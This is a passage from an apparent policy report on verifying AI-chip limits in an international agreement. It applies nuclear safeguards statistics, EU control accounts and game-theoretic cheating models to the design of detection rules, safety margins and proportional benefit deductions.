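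| Chips added per quarter | Page's test: mean quarters to alarm | Undeclared chips by then | Separate tests: mean quarters to alarm | Undeclared chips by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 4,800 | 60 | 6,000 |
| 250 | 27 | 6,700 | 42 | 10,400 |
| 350 | 19 | 6,800 | 33 | 11,600 |
| 500 | 13 | 6,600 | 24 | 11,900 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 6,000 | 9.1 | 9,100 |
| 2,000 | 2.8 | 5,600 | 2.4 | 4,900 |

Under Page's test, the recipient accumulates between 4,800 and 6,800 chips on average at any of these paces. Going slowly lets it continue for longer but gains it hardly any extra chips. Under separate tests, a recipient that adds 500 chips a quarter ends up with more than twice as many as one that adds 2,000.

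Page's test is still weak against the slowest pace of cheating. A recipient that adds 100 a quarter sets it off after 12 years on average, but an honest recipient sets it off after 19 years, so an alarm is poor evidence of cheating.

### What quick detection sacrifices

At 2,000 chips a quarter, the separate tests are slightly faster than Page's test. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* treats the conflict between sensitivity and timeliness as unavoidable in nuclear safeguards, because no single procedure is best at both. The usual compromise is a sequential test, which can raise an alarm after any balance. Markin and Shipley (1982) note in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* that such tests find a loss sooner on average than fixed-length tests.

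Testing early can reduce the chance of detecting a loss only slightly. In the simplest case that Avenhaus and colleagues calculated, a plant loses 19.9 kilograms of plutonium over two periods. Testing only the total detects the loss 95% of the time. Testing the running sum after each period, with the same 5% overall false-alarm rate, detects it about 93% of the time and can give the warning one period sooner.

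Over 60 periods, the pattern of the loss matters far more. They tested the raw balances, and also tested what was left of each balance after subtracting the value predicted from earlier ones. The table shows the chance of detection for some of their cases, again with a 5% overall false-alarm rate.

| Loss | Running sum | Page's test, raw balances | Page's test, adjusted balances |
|---|---|---|---|
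| 500 kg, evenly over all 60 periods | 90% | 94% | 26% |
| 50 kg, evenly over all 60 periods | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| 50 kg, evenly over the first 40 periods | 12% | 9% | over 99% |
| 50 kg, in two blocks of six periods | 9% | 9% | over 99% |

The adjusted test detects changes very well. When the thefts began in period 10, it raised an alarm around period 14 on average. But a constant loss that starts on the first day soon becomes part of the prediction, and the adjusted test then does little better than chance. The running sum can still detect a constant loss, but the loss has to be much larger.

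Avenhaus and colleagues therefore suggest using two tests together, one on the cumulative sum and one on the adjusted balances, and dividing the permitted false alarms between them. For an inducement regime, the blind spot is a reason to inspect a recipient thoroughly before the benefits start, because if the recipient is already cheating by a steady amount when monitoring begins, the provider has no honest period for comparison.

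A more elaborate method is to test every stretch of consecutive balances. Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982), in *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems*, did this for 25 balances, which contain 325 stretches. They combined the results into a single score and used simulation to find the threshold that gave a 5% overall false-alarm rate. Testing only the stretch that contained the loss worked better, but an inspector would have to know in advance which stretch that was.

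### Bias grows as fast as the cheating

Over 60 periods, the sum of the model plant's balances has a standard error of 154 kilograms. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. A single balance has a standard error of 4 kilograms, so if the 60 balances were independent, their sum would have a standard error of about 31 kilograms, and a loss of 50 kilograms would be reasonably easy to see.

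Nearly all of that error comes from bias. An instrument that reads 1% too high one day still reads 1% too high the next, and Avenhaus and colleagues assume that nobody recalibrates the instruments during the 60 periods. Recalibrating everything after each period would cut the standard error from 154 kilograms to 20.8. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the loss inspectors could detect with 95% probability would fall from about 508 kilograms to 68.

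If σ is the random error in one period and β is the typical size of an unknown constant bias, the standard error of a sum over n periods is

√(nσ² + n²β²).

Suppose the provider's quarterly estimates also have an unknown constant bias, typically of about 300 chips. Over n quarters, the random error in the total grows with √n, but the bias grows with n, as does the number of chips taken by a steady cheat, so waiting longer eventually stops helping. After two years, the provider has a 29% chance of detecting a cheat who takes 500 chips a quarter, compared with 41% without the bias. With the bias, the chance never rises above 51%, however many years the provider waits.

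Page's test has the same weakness. If the estimates are always 300 too high, an honest recipient sets off an alarm after 23 quarters on average instead of 77. If they are always 300 too low, a recipient that adds 300 a quarter looks exactly like an honest one for as long as the agreement lasts. A higher k would compensate for estimates that are too high, but it would also let a cheating recipient add more each quarter without building up a score.

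Bias is one cause of correlated errors, where the error in one period helps to predict the error in another. Analysts who ignore this correlation will set the threshold far too low. In the model plant, they would expect a standard error of 31 kilograms and set the threshold at 51. But the true standard error is 154, so an honest operator would exceed the threshold 37% of the time instead of 5%. Smith and colleagues give a similar warning about instruments that share a calibration.

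Chip estimates based on electricity use carry the same risk, since they all rest on one assumption about power per chip. The agreement should therefore require analysts to state random error and possible bias separately, and should end any test of the summed deviations once bias dominates.

### Why counting the stock again works better

Correlation can also help. The closing stock of one period is the opening stock of the next, so each intermediate count enters two balances with opposite signs. When inspectors add the balances, those counts cancel:

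sum of MUFs = first stock count + all receipts − all shipments − last stock count

Only two stock counts remain in the sum, however many periods it covers, but the errors in every receipt and shipment remain too. In a model by Argentesi and colleagues, every random error and every bias has a standard deviation of 0.1 units. The standard error is 0.24 units for one balance and 3.61 units for the sum of 25 balances. The two remaining stock counts account for less than 0.2% of the variance of that sum (the square of its standard error), while biases in measuring receipts and shipments account for 96%.

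A provider should therefore estimate the total undeclared stock whenever it can, instead of adding up estimates of each quarter's additions. Suppose it estimates the recipient's total every quarter, with an independent standard error of 1,000 chips each time. It uses the same threshold as before, 2.49 standard errors, which keeps the false-alarm rate over eight quarters at 5%. A recipient that adds 500 chips a quarter has 500 undeclared chips at the first estimate, 1,000 at the second and 4,000 at the eighth. The provider catches it within two years more than 99% of the time, on average in the fourth or fifth quarter. By then the recipient has about 2,300 undeclared chips, compared with 6,600 when the provider used Page's test on the quarterly additions.

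A constant bias also does less harm to stock counts than to sums of quarterly estimates. If a method overcounts by 300, a stock count taken after ten years is still only 300 too high, while the sum of 40 quarterly estimates with the same bias would be 12,000 too high.

The improvement from repeated counts depends on their errors being independent. If inspectors miss the same locked building every time, repetition adds nothing, and they may not be able to count chips at an undeclared site at all. The provider can reduce the first problem by changing inspection teams, methods and the order of sites.

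### Keeping the same starting point

Cumulative accounting works only if the starting point stays fixed. Suppose the provider tests the sum of the quarterly estimates but resets it to zero after the first year. With the overall false-alarm rate still at 5%, its chance of catching a deviation of 500 a quarter over two years falls from 41% to 31%. If it resets the sum every quarter, it is testing each quarter separately, and the chance falls to 17%. The parents in Schelling's example made the same mistake when they compared each of the child's positions with the last one they had accepted.

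There are legitimate reasons to want to reset the running total. Avenhaus and colleagues note that all parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty want the safeguards authority to declare at regular intervals that no material is missing, which is hard to reconcile with a test that has no end date. A provider that supplies benefits year by year will want to issue similar certificates. The recipient will then argue that a certificate for last year means that year's deviations no longer count. To prevent this, the agreement can specify that a certificate settles the recipient's right to benefits already supplied but leaves the running total unchanged.

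In 1958 the statistician K. B. Stewart proposed a statistically sound way to update a starting figure, which is to take a weighted average of the book stock and the measured stock, with more weight on whichever is more precise. The average is a better estimate of the true stock than either figure alone. But it also absorbs part of every past discrepancy, so a provider that uses it should keep the original series next to it. If an audit later finds a mistake, such as a shipment entered twice, the provider should recalculate every total since the agreement began rather than simply declare the latest figure correct.

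### The safety margin

No accounting method detects cheating immediately, so a limit set exactly at the dangerous level would come too late. The safety margin is the most that a recipient could gain before the provider detects the cheating and stops it:

permitted level = dangerous level − (gain before the alarm + gain during the response)

The average gain before an alarm is too low to use here, because about half of cases may be worse. Under Page's test, a recipient that adds 500 undeclared chips a quarter has 6,600 on average at the alarm. But a calculation similar to Siegmund's suggests that about one in ten such recipients would still be undetected after six years, with 12,000 chips. With a fresh stock count every quarter, fewer than one in ten would get past 3,000.

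Suppose the provider also needs two quarters to investigate, decide and remove hardware. Once inspectors start asking questions, the recipient has little reason to keep adding chips slowly, so the drafter should assume the recipient will add them as fast as it can. If that is 5,000 chips a quarter, the recipient adds another 10,000 during the response. The margin is then 22,000 chips with Page's test on quarterly additions and 13,000 with stock counts.

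If the drafters considered 120,000 H100-equivalents dangerous, they could permit 107,000 using stock counts but only 98,000 using the other method, which is less than the recipient in the example already declares. Most of the 13,000 margin under stock counts comes from the time taken to respond, so after switching to stock counts the provider would gain more from a faster response procedure than from better instruments.

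For some dangers, no plausible margin is enough. A running total of chips can protect against a large breakout that needs tens of thousands of them, but not against a single training run that the 2025 draft treaty would forbid, because a few hundred chips could be enough for one.

### The European Union's control account

The European Union already sets both annual and cumulative limits on deviations in government spending. Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1263* requires the European Commission to keep a control account for each member state. The account tracks how far the state's net spending departs from a path set by the Council, which represents member governments. Spending above the path counts as a debit and spending below it as a credit.

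According to the European Commission's *Bulgaria, Germany, Estonia, Latvia, Slovenia* (2026), the Commission should prepare a report on a state whose debits exceed 0.3% of gross domestic product (GDP) in one year or 0.6% in total, if the state's debt is above 60% of GDP and its budget is not close to balance.

A state that overspends by 0.25% of GDP every year stays within the annual limit but exceeds the cumulative one in the third year, while a state that overspends by 0.4% in a single year exceeds the annual limit. Together, the two limits cover both protracted and abrupt deviations, much as the two nuclear tests do. The initial consequence is also mild, since crossing a limit leads to an examination in which the Commission and the Council must consider other relevant factors.

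In the 2025 accounts, Spain and Slovenia exceeded the annual limit but not the cumulative one, and neither faced a full examination of its debt. Slovenia had an escape clause that allows extra defence spending of up to 1.5% of GDP from 2025 to 2028, and the Commission assumed that the Council would grant Spain one as well. After this adjustment, Spain's account showed a credit, and Slovenia's debit was within the 0.6% cumulative limit. The rule did record the deviations, and the governments had a serious reason for the exception. But the exception is two and a half times as large as the cumulative limit, so for now it has more effect on how much a state may spend. An AI agreement with a tight cumulative limit and a generous emergency clause would have the same problem.

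The starting point can also move. According to the Council of the European Union's *Specifications on the Implementation of the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025), each spending plan sets growth rates from the latest available data on actual spending. Past overspending therefore raises the starting point of the next plan, unless the new growth rates are low enough to offset it. An agreement on chips should state the starting point as a number as of a named date and keep that number when the parties renew.

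A provider that had to rely on summed estimates could not copy the cumulative limit directly. Suppose it set the limit at 8,000 undeclared chips. After four years, the standard error of the sum would be 4,000, and an honest recipient's estimated total would have a 2.3% chance of exceeding the limit at that review. After nine years, the standard error would be 6,000 and the chance would be 9%. With stock counts, the error would stay at 1,000, and the same limit could remain in force indefinitely.

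### What a compute ledger would need

The control account uses published figures. Most of its spending data come from national accounts that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has validated, and the Commission calculates some adjustments with a method agreed beforehand. A ledger of computing hardware would need a comparable source, but none currently exists.

Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium or public spending, because they are separate objects that can carry serial numbers. Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site almost exactly, so most of the standard error of 1,000 in the running example must come from chips outside the declared sites.

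A material balance drawn around the declared sites will not reveal those chips. If a recipient buys 500 through a front company and never enters them in the books, they are missing from both the book stock and the counted stock, so the MUF is zero. To find them, the provider has to draw the balance around the supply chain. It would take the number of chips that manufacturers have produced, subtract those that registered owners hold or have certifiably destroyed, and investigate the remainder. This requires the manufacturers' production records, the chip registry described earlier, and a good opening count, because chips sold before the ledger begins may be missing from both sides of the balance.

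The provider also can't assume that the recipient's entries are honest. The nuclear tests described so far assume that the plant operator reports honest data. Avenhaus and Leitner (1983), in *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data*, drop that assumption. They define D as the sum of the differences between the operator's measurements and the inspector's. For a single period, the best test subtracts D from the material unaccounted for (MUF). For a series of periods, it combines the two with weights that depend on their variances. Falsified data must also stay consistent from one period to the next, which gives the inspector more chances to detect the falsification. A compute ledger would therefore need counts that inspectors make themselves, at sites they choose, and a rule for combining those counts with the recipient's declarations.

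Conversion into H100-equivalents needs similar care. If the technical body raises a chip's value from 1.0 to 1.2 H100s, a recipient with 50,000 of them gains 10,000 H100-equivalents without buying anything. The ledger should record the physical chips, apply any new conversion rate to both the opening and current stock, and report the resulting change separately from real additions.

A ledger of training computation would be harder to keep. The lineage rules discussed earlier add up the FLOP used over a model's life, but finished computation leaves no stock to count. Inspectors can only rely on logs and estimates, and any constant bias in the estimates will carry into every later total. A provider that wants one cumulative figure to decide when benefits end would do better to base it on chips, and to use training totals to decide which models to examine.

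## How a recipient that knows the rule adapts to it

Most of the cheats in the last section fixed their pace in advance. A government that has read the withdrawal rule can watch how the provider reacts, then speed up, pause or wait for a review to pass. Drafters need to know how much a government can gain by adapting and which features of a rule make that easy.

### A cheat that can see how much the provider suspects

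Ekström, Lindensjö and Olofsson (2020), in *How to detect a salami slicer*, study a game between an account holder and a fraudster who may or may not exist. The account balance fluctuates at random, and the fraudster, if there is one, steals from it continuously at a rate they can change at any moment. The account holder sees only the balance. She starts with a belief p that a fraudster exists and revises it as the balance moves. At any time she can shut the fraudster out for good at a cost of M, which she pays even if nobody was stealing. Both sides discount the future at rate r.

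In the running example, the account holder is the provider, time is in quarters and chips are in thousands. The random fluctuation is the provider's standard error of 1,000 chips a quarter, and r = 0.05 corresponds to the earlier discount factor of about 0.95. M is the number of undeclared chips, in thousands, that would do as much harm as revocation does to the provider. In the earlier example, revocation did five times as much harm as a step of 500 chips, so M = 2.5.

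Ekström and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve by changing only its own. If M is not too large, the provider revokes as soon as its belief reaches

b = Mπ√r / (√π + 2M√r).

Here b is a probability, not the value of benefits as before. An active cheat's average future take, discounted to the present, is

v(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − b)p / (2b(1 − p))) / √(2r),

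where Φ⁻¹ reverses the Φ of the last section, turning a share of the bell curve back into a number of standard errors. The table assumes that the provider starts with a 10% belief that the recipient is cheating.

| Harm done by revocation (M) | Belief at which the provider revokes | Cheat's average take, in chips | Honest recipients that eventually lose their benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 3,700 | 24% |
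| 2.5 | 61% | 5,700 | 7% |
| 3 | 68% | 6,100 | 5% |

When revocation harms the provider less, the provider acts sooner and a cheating recipient takes less. But the provider also acts on weaker evidence, so more honest recipients lose their benefits. Their loss is part of the model only if the drafter includes it in M.

The cheat takes most when the provider suspects it least. With M = 3, its pace changes as follows.

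| Provider's belief | Chips the cheat takes per quarter | Further chips it can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 8,900 |
| 10% | 730 | 6,100 |
| 30% | 550 | 4,000 |
| 50% | 410 | 2,200 |
| 68% | 250 | 0 |

When the belief is at 50%, a quarter at the expected pace of 410 chips raises it by about two percentage points on average. Pausing for the quarter lowers it by about two points, and doubling the pace raises it by about six. Random errors typically move it by about ten points in either direction, which hides the effect of the cheating.

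A cheat that pauses gives up 410 chips now, but the resulting drop in suspicion allows additional later theft worth 410 chips. The loss and gain are equal at every level of suspicion below the trigger. The proof therefore implies that any cheat that continues until the provider revokes will take the same discounted total on average, whatever its pace. Page's cumulative sum test came close to having this property, which is a good one for a rule to have.

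The cheat slows down but never stops taking chips. If the provider expected no theft at some level of belief, a high estimate at that level would not make it more suspicious. The cheat could then take chips without raising suspicion, so the provider's expectation would be wrong.

### When a fixed trigger stops being believable

The formula for b works only up to M = √π / (2√r), which is about 3.96 at r = 0.05. Above that, a provider that reached the trigger would prefer to wait. With M = 5, for example, the formula would put the trigger at 88%. The cheat takes only about 250 chips a quarter near the trigger, so the provider would expect to lose about 220 by waiting another quarter, while putting off a loss of 5,000 by a quarter is worth about 250. A cheat that foresaw that the provider would wait would have no reason to slow down.

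Ekström and colleagues find an equilibrium for this case in which the provider randomises. With M = 5, it does nothing until its belief reaches 85%. It then revokes at random, at a rate that starts at about 14% a quarter and rises steeply. At 87% it revokes immediately. A government would find it hard to explain to its allies that it had decided at random whether to cut off a partner. A binding commitment to a fixed trigger, or a response that does the provider less harm, would avoid this problem.

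### What the model leaves out

The paper calls its model stylised. The fraudster is either active throughout or absent throughout, so a recipient cannot start cheating late or stop once it has started. The account is unlimited, so there is no point at which extra chips become much more harmful. The account holder can only stop everything or do nothing, which rules out partial penalties.

The model also gives the cheat an advantage, because the cheat sees the same estimates as the provider and can work out exactly how much the provider suspects. But the cheat is harder to deter than a real recipient because it has no benefits to lose. Under an inducement regime, a recipient may do better by complying, as the slope condition showed. The finding that the cheat never stops therefore applies to recipients that have already decided the benefits are not worth complying for.

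### A running tally or periodic reviews

A provider can keep one tally from the first day or judge each period separately. *Test-then-Punish* compares the two approaches in games where players agree on how often each of them will take each action but see only the actions taken.

Suppose an honest recipient spends 10% of its computing time on research and the rest on services. Inspectors make random spot checks, each showing only what a machine is doing at that moment. In a continuous test, the provider keeps a single score that starts at 1. After each check, the provider multiplies the score by the frequency of the observed activity, as estimated from earlier checks, divided by its agreed frequency. If earlier checks suggest that the recipient spends 20% of its time on research, seeing research again doubles the score, while seeing service work multiplies it by 8/9.

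The provider punishes when the score reaches 20. An honest recipient has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that score, however long the agreement lasts. A recipient that spends 20% of its time on research from the start would typically reach it after about 120 checks.

The paper guarantees detection only for steady deviations, because no test can be powerful against every pattern. A recipient that has behaved well for a long time can exploit this gap. If it passes 300 checks honestly and then switches to 20% research, the score takes about 270 more checks to reach 20, because the honest checks keep the estimated frequency low.

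A block test starts again after a fixed number of checks. Suppose each block has 120 checks and the provider punishes after 18 or more sightings of research. A recipient with a 20% chance of being seen doing research at each check fails more than nine blocks in ten, whatever its earlier record. The paper's guarantee for block tests covers any pattern of deviation, since a player that passes a block can have gained only up to the permitted margin, plus a little by taking its most valuable actions early in the block.

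But false alarms add up. An honest recipient fails about one block in twenty, so over ten blocks it has roughly a 40% chance of failing at least once. *Test-then-Punish* proves that wrongful punishment is certain to happen eventually under this kind of block test.

Neither guarantee transfers directly to quarterly estimates. With two players, two actions and a tolerated error of 0.1, the proof for block tests uses blocks of about 1.1 million rounds. The trade-off still matters when designing a rule. A false alarm does the most harm when it leads to revocation, so a running tally with a controlled false-alarm rate is the better basis for that decision. Periodic reviews suit inquiries, where a false alarm does much less harm, and they can detect a late change that the tally is slow to reflect.

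### Credit for past good conduct

Earlier honest conduct also makes later cheating harder to detect when the provider uses a simple sum. If four honest years precede two years of adding 500 chips a quarter, and the sum covers all six years, the chance of detection falls from 41% to 20%, because the honest years add error to the sum but no cheating. Page's test limits this effect.

There is also an argument for a treaty that grants credit on purpose. *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022) derives the best way for an employer to monitor a worker whose effort it cannot see. When the employer wants persistent effort, it looks for rare signs of bad conduct and dismisses the worker as soon as one appears. Over time these signs become more precise and less frequent, so the worker becomes harder to dismiss, and the prospect of that security is part of the reward for good work.

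In an inducement regime, the same policy would give a recipient a reason to comply in the early years, but it would also loosen supervision just when better training methods make a given stock of chips more dangerous. Wong's employer can choose its monitoring technology and commit to a plan, while a provider has only ambiguous estimates of hidden chips. Rewarding a good record with longer supply contracts or less paperwork would be safer than tolerating more undeclared chips. Unused allowances should also expire, or a recipient could comply for ten years and then use all ten years' allowances in one quarter.

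### Whether to publish the trigger

If the trigger is published, an honest government knows how to keep its benefits and outsiders can check that the provider has applied the rule fairly, but a cheat also knows how far it can go. Public transport companies face a similar choice between uniformed and plainclothes inspectors. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections, explains that uniformed inspectors deter opportunists by making detection seem more likely, but passengers can also spot and avoid them. Plainclothes inspectors may catch more offenders while deterring fewer.

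Keeping the allowance secret is most useful when measurement is exact. Suppose inspectors can count chips perfectly and a published rule allows 1,000 surplus chips for clerical errors. A recipient can then keep 1,000 extra chips without risk of being flagged. If the provider secretly draws the allowance at random each quarter, between zero and 2,000, every 100 extra chips add five percentage points to that risk. However, honest governments with untidy records can no longer be sure that a small mistake will fall within the allowance.

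When estimates are noisy, measurement error already makes the outcome uncertain, so a secret trigger adds nothing useful. Suppose the provider tosses a coin each quarter to choose a threshold of 1.645 or 3 standard errors, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 2.6% a quarter. With a discount factor of 0.95, this rule deters a first small step if the quarterly gain from 1,000 chips is at most 69% of the quarterly benefits. A single published threshold of 1.95 standard errors has the same false-alarm rate and deters the step if the gain is at most 76%. If the errors follow a bell curve, no random mixture of thresholds deters a first small step better than a single threshold with the same false-alarm rate.

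The cheat in Ekström and colleagues' model can adjust its pace so precisely because it knows the provider's current belief. A provider can announce its threshold without revealing that belief, by keeping each estimate confidential until it makes a finding. However, a recipient that is asked for an explanation will still learn that it has attracted attention.

Secret triggers also have a political disadvantage, because a provider could move one to punish a recipient it had fallen out with and nobody could prove it. If drafters still want a secret allowance, the provider could deposit the value with a neutral body before each quarter begins and reveal it afterwards.

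### When to inspect

The case for hiding inspection dates is stronger. The last section favoured fresh stock counts over sums of estimates, but a recipient that knows the date of a count can move its surplus chips beforehand.

*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment in markets where vendors were selling hake illegally. The researchers varied how often inspectors came and how predictable their visits were, then sent mystery shoppers to see what vendors did. Hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination. In markets with a predictable schedule, freezing the fish, another way to evade enforcement, rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second, as vendors had more time to learn the schedule. More inspections can therefore make evasion easier if people can learn from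 them when to expect the next one. A state with warehouses and an intelligence service should be able to adapt at least as quickly as these vendors did.

Random dates can also leave long gaps between inspections. If a provider has a one-in-twelve chance of inspecting each month, it makes one visit a year on average. The recipient can never assume that next month is safe, but the provider makes no visits in about 35% of years.

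Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, analyse this conflict for a regulator and a firm that cares about its reputation. Random inspections at a constant rate are best when the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, and scheduled reviews are best when it mainly wants information. A regulator that wants both should leave each firm alone for a fixed period after an inspection, then inspect some firms as soon as that period ends and the rest at random after that.

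The quiet period works in the model because quality lasts, so inspectors may still see the effects of neglect at their next visit. But a recipient can move chips by lorry without leaving such evidence. An AI agreement should therefore always keep some chance of a surprise visit and add a scheduled annual count to gather information.

Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) defend scheduled inspections in *Relational enforcement*, which models an agent who should both comply and report lapses. They find that predictable inspection cycles achieve the highest possible compliance if inspections are suspended while the agent is reporting a lapse. This could suit tolerated or ambiguous steps, where the provider wants an honest government to come forward. It seems riskier for hidden steps, because a recipient could confess to a small problem to keep inspectors away from a larger one.

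The provider also has to consider how much benefit is left to withdraw. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies an employer that can pay only a limited bonus and so uses future opportunities as a reward. A later review rests on better evidence but leaves fewer opportunities to grant or withhold, and a very early review does more harm than good.

Suppose the provider in a five-year supply deal tests the sum of its estimates once, with a 5% false-alarm rate, and withdraws all remaining benefits if the recipient fails. A recipient that cheats adds 500 chips a quarter.

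| Time of the review | Chance of detection | Quarters of benefits left | Average loss for the cheat, in quarters of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 26% | 16 | 4.2 |
| After 2 years | 41% | 12 | 4.9 |
| After 4 years | 64% | 4 | 2.6 |

A review at two years exposes the recipient to the greatest loss of any of these dates. But after a single announced review, the recipient knows that no other is coming. Cetemen and colleagues show that a random review date can ease the conflict between gathering evidence and still having something to withhold. In a supply deal, several possible dates would also keep the recipient uncertain for longer. If the parties expect to renew the deal, the provider keeps some leverage even near its end.

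### Reports that cluster just below a limit

A recipient that aims just below a published limit may leave a visible pattern in its declarations. If many recipients or agencies do this, declarations will cluster just below the limit and be scarce just above it.

Suppose an agreement requires a report for any purchase of more than 600 chips. Auditors search manufacturers' sales records and find 30 purchases of 501 to 600 chips but only ten of 601 to 700. If the limit had no effect and purchase sizes varied smoothly, the two ranges should contain about the same number. If the 40 purchases were also independent, the chance of at least 30 falling in the lower range would then be only about one in 900.

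The auditors need records from below the limit to make this comparison. If recipients report only purchases above 600, the provider never sees the suspicious ones below it. Sellers should therefore log small sales even if nobody reviews them individually. The method also works only for figures the recipient controls, such as purchase sizes and declared training runs. Noisy estimates of hidden chips will not form a sharp cluster even if the recipient is aiming for one.

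Purchases can cluster at or just below a limit for innocent reasons besides the wish to avoid paperwork. Equipment comes in standard sizes, and a site with two eight-chip servers of H100s sits exactly at the 2025 draft treaty's limit of 16 without anyone having planned it. Comparing purchases before and after the limit took effect would separate some of these causes, but it would not distinguish a government hiding a programme from one avoiding paperwork. A cluster is a good reason to ask for the purchase orders and see who placed them, but too weak a reason to withdraw benefits.

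### Testing a draft rule before signing it

Drafters can find many of these weaknesses by simulating the rule. They should write it as a program that takes each quarter's estimates and declarations and returns the provider's response. A clause that nobody can program is probably too vague for two governments to apply in the same way. Drafters should then run the program on a simulated honest recipient to find the false-alarm rate, using realistic errors that include occasional blunders and constant bias.

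Next, the drafters should give a simulated cheat everything a real one would know, including the text of the rule and any notices from the provider. The simulated cheat should try adding chips steadily at several rates, adding them in bursts, pausing after a warning, and starting late. For each plan, the drafters record how many chips the recipient gains before the provider responds, and how likely a response is. The largest total matters more than the average across plans, because a recipient can run the same simulation and choose the plan that works best for it.

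The method exposes a serious fault in the earlier rule, under which the first two findings above 1.645 standard errors in a calendar year are excused and the third is a formal breach. Suppose the provider consults the recipient after every finding, and the recipient can add at most 5,000 chips a quarter. The results below cover two years and are calculated directly, because the rule is simple enough not to need a simulation.

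| Recipient's plan | Average chips added | Chance of a formal breach |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.1% |
| Steady: 500 every quarter | 4,000 | 1.5% |
| Steady: 2,000 every quarter | 10,900 | 79% |
| Pausing: 2,000 a quarter until the year's second finding, then nothing until January | 11,200 | 11% |
| Bursting: 5,000 in each of the year's first two quarters, then nothing | 19,000 | 19% |
| Late: nothing until July, then 5,000 a quarter, stopping at the year's second finding | 19,000 | 1% |

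The rule looks strong against a recipient that steadily adds 2,000 chips a quarter. A recipient that pauses after its second finding gains slightly more at about a seventh of the risk. One that cheats late, once it knows that false alarms have not used up its allowance, gains 19,000 chips with almost no risk and can repeat this every year. The earlier safety margin of 13,000 chips would not be enough.

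The rule is flawed because it counts findings but ignores their size. Adding Page's test, with the settings used in the last section, would fix most of the problem. If the score starts at zero, 5,000 chips in one quarter would set off an alarm 77% of the time, and a second such quarter would almost always do so. Withholding notices until the end of the year would also stop the recipient from timing its pauses, but it would delay the questions that honest governments can answer to clear themselves.

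After each repair, the drafters should rerun every plan, since a change that blocks bursts may let a slow cheat gain more. They should also ask people who did not write the rule to try to beat it, or have a computer search for better plans. A skilled cheat might still gain more than the worst total they find, so the safety margin should exceed that total.

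## Matching the withdrawal of benefits to the total

If the provider withdraws benefits only when undeclared chips pass a single threshold, a cheating party can add chips below that threshold with little or no penalty. The provider can prevent this by reducing benefits as the estimated total of undeclared chips rises.

### Revocation, ladders and deductions

Under full revocation, the recipient loses all benefits once the estimated number of undeclared chips crosses a threshold. Under a ladder, there are several thresholds, and the recipient loses a larger share of the benefits at each one. Under a proportional deduction, the recipient loses a fixed amount for each undeclared chip in the estimate.

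The following comparison uses invented numbers. As in the earlier stock counts, the provider's quarterly estimate of the undeclared stock has a standard error of 1,000 chips. For every 1,000 undeclared chips it holds, the recipient gains the equivalent of 10% of its benefits each quarter. To keep the comparison fair, revocation lasts only one quarter and applies when the estimate exceeds 2,000 chips. The ladder removes a quarter of the benefits when the estimate exceeds 1,000 chips, half when it exceeds 2,000 and all when it exceeds 3,000. The proportional rule deducts 12% of the benefits per 1,000 chips estimated and adds benefits at the same rate when the estimate is negative. The last three columns show how much more a cheat loses on average than an honest recipient.

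| Undeclared chips held | Gain, as a share of quarterly benefits | Extra loss, revocation for a quarter | Extra loss, ladder | Extra loss, proportional deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 5% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 13.6% | 13.0% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 47.7% | 36.9% | 24% |

Only the proportional deduction exceeds the gain from cheating in every row. Under the other rules, cheating yields a small profit here because random errors make it uncertain which side of a threshold the count will fall on. That profit grows as measurement improves. With an exact count, a recipient could hold 2,000 chips without losing any benefits under revocation and 1,000 under the ladder, but none under the proportional rule.

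Permanent revocation would deter all four of these steps if the recipient believed the threat. But false alarms would reduce the value of complying from 20 quarters of benefits to about 14, and the provider would have to end the whole arrangement over 500 chips. A 6% deduction is easier to carry out. If its side effects are also 6% as large as those of revocation, then in the earlier example it harms the provider by 0.3, compared with 1 from the step itself.

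### Why refunds matter

Let s be the recipient's undeclared stock in thousands of chips, g its quarterly gain per thousand, and t the deduction per thousand. The provider's estimate is s + e, where e is a random error that averages zero. The average deduction is therefore

average of t(s + e) = ts.

The recipient gains gs and loses ts, so if t is greater than g, every undeclared chip leaves it worse off on average. This condition doesn't depend on the standard error. A constant bias doesn't weaken deterrence either, because it changes the amount withdrawn equally whatever the recipient does. But it is still unfair, since an estimate that is always 300 too high would take 3.6% of an honest recipient's benefits every quarter.

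The result depends on refunding the recipient when the estimate is negative. Without refunds, the recipient loses t times the estimate, but only when the estimate is positive. An honest recipient's estimate is negative half the time, and in those quarters one more chip does not increase the withdrawal. The first unit then reduces its benefits by only t/2 on average, so t has to exceed 2g to deter it. The honest recipient also loses benefits to every positive error without recovering any from negative ones. With a standard error of σ, its average loss is tσ/√(2π), or about 0.4tσ a quarter. That is 4.8% of its benefits at a rate of 12%, and 8% at the 20% needed to deter the first chip.

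A refund could be a credit against later deductions, so that the provider never has to supply more than it promised. The credit should not count towards the separate test for revocation, or a run of low estimates would give the recipient room for a large step. If refunds are given and errors in the estimates are independent, an honest recipient's net deductions over four years would typically come to about half of one quarter's benefits in either direction, or 3% of the four-year total.

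The provider should base the deduction on the total stock of added chips and repeat it every quarter. With the discount factor used earlier, a one-time deduction when the recipient adds chips would have to be about 20 times as large to cancel a lasting gain. The provider should also estimate the stock from a fresh count each time. If it instead added up quarterly estimates and gave no refunds, an honest recipient would be losing 19% of its benefits after four years.

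Hidden chips are the main weakness. If a cheat stores them where the provider's methods work badly, 1,000 extra chips might raise the estimate by only 600 on average. The rate then has to exceed 17% instead of 10%. If the chips don't raise the estimate at all, no rate is high enough.

### Why deductions also need a hard limit

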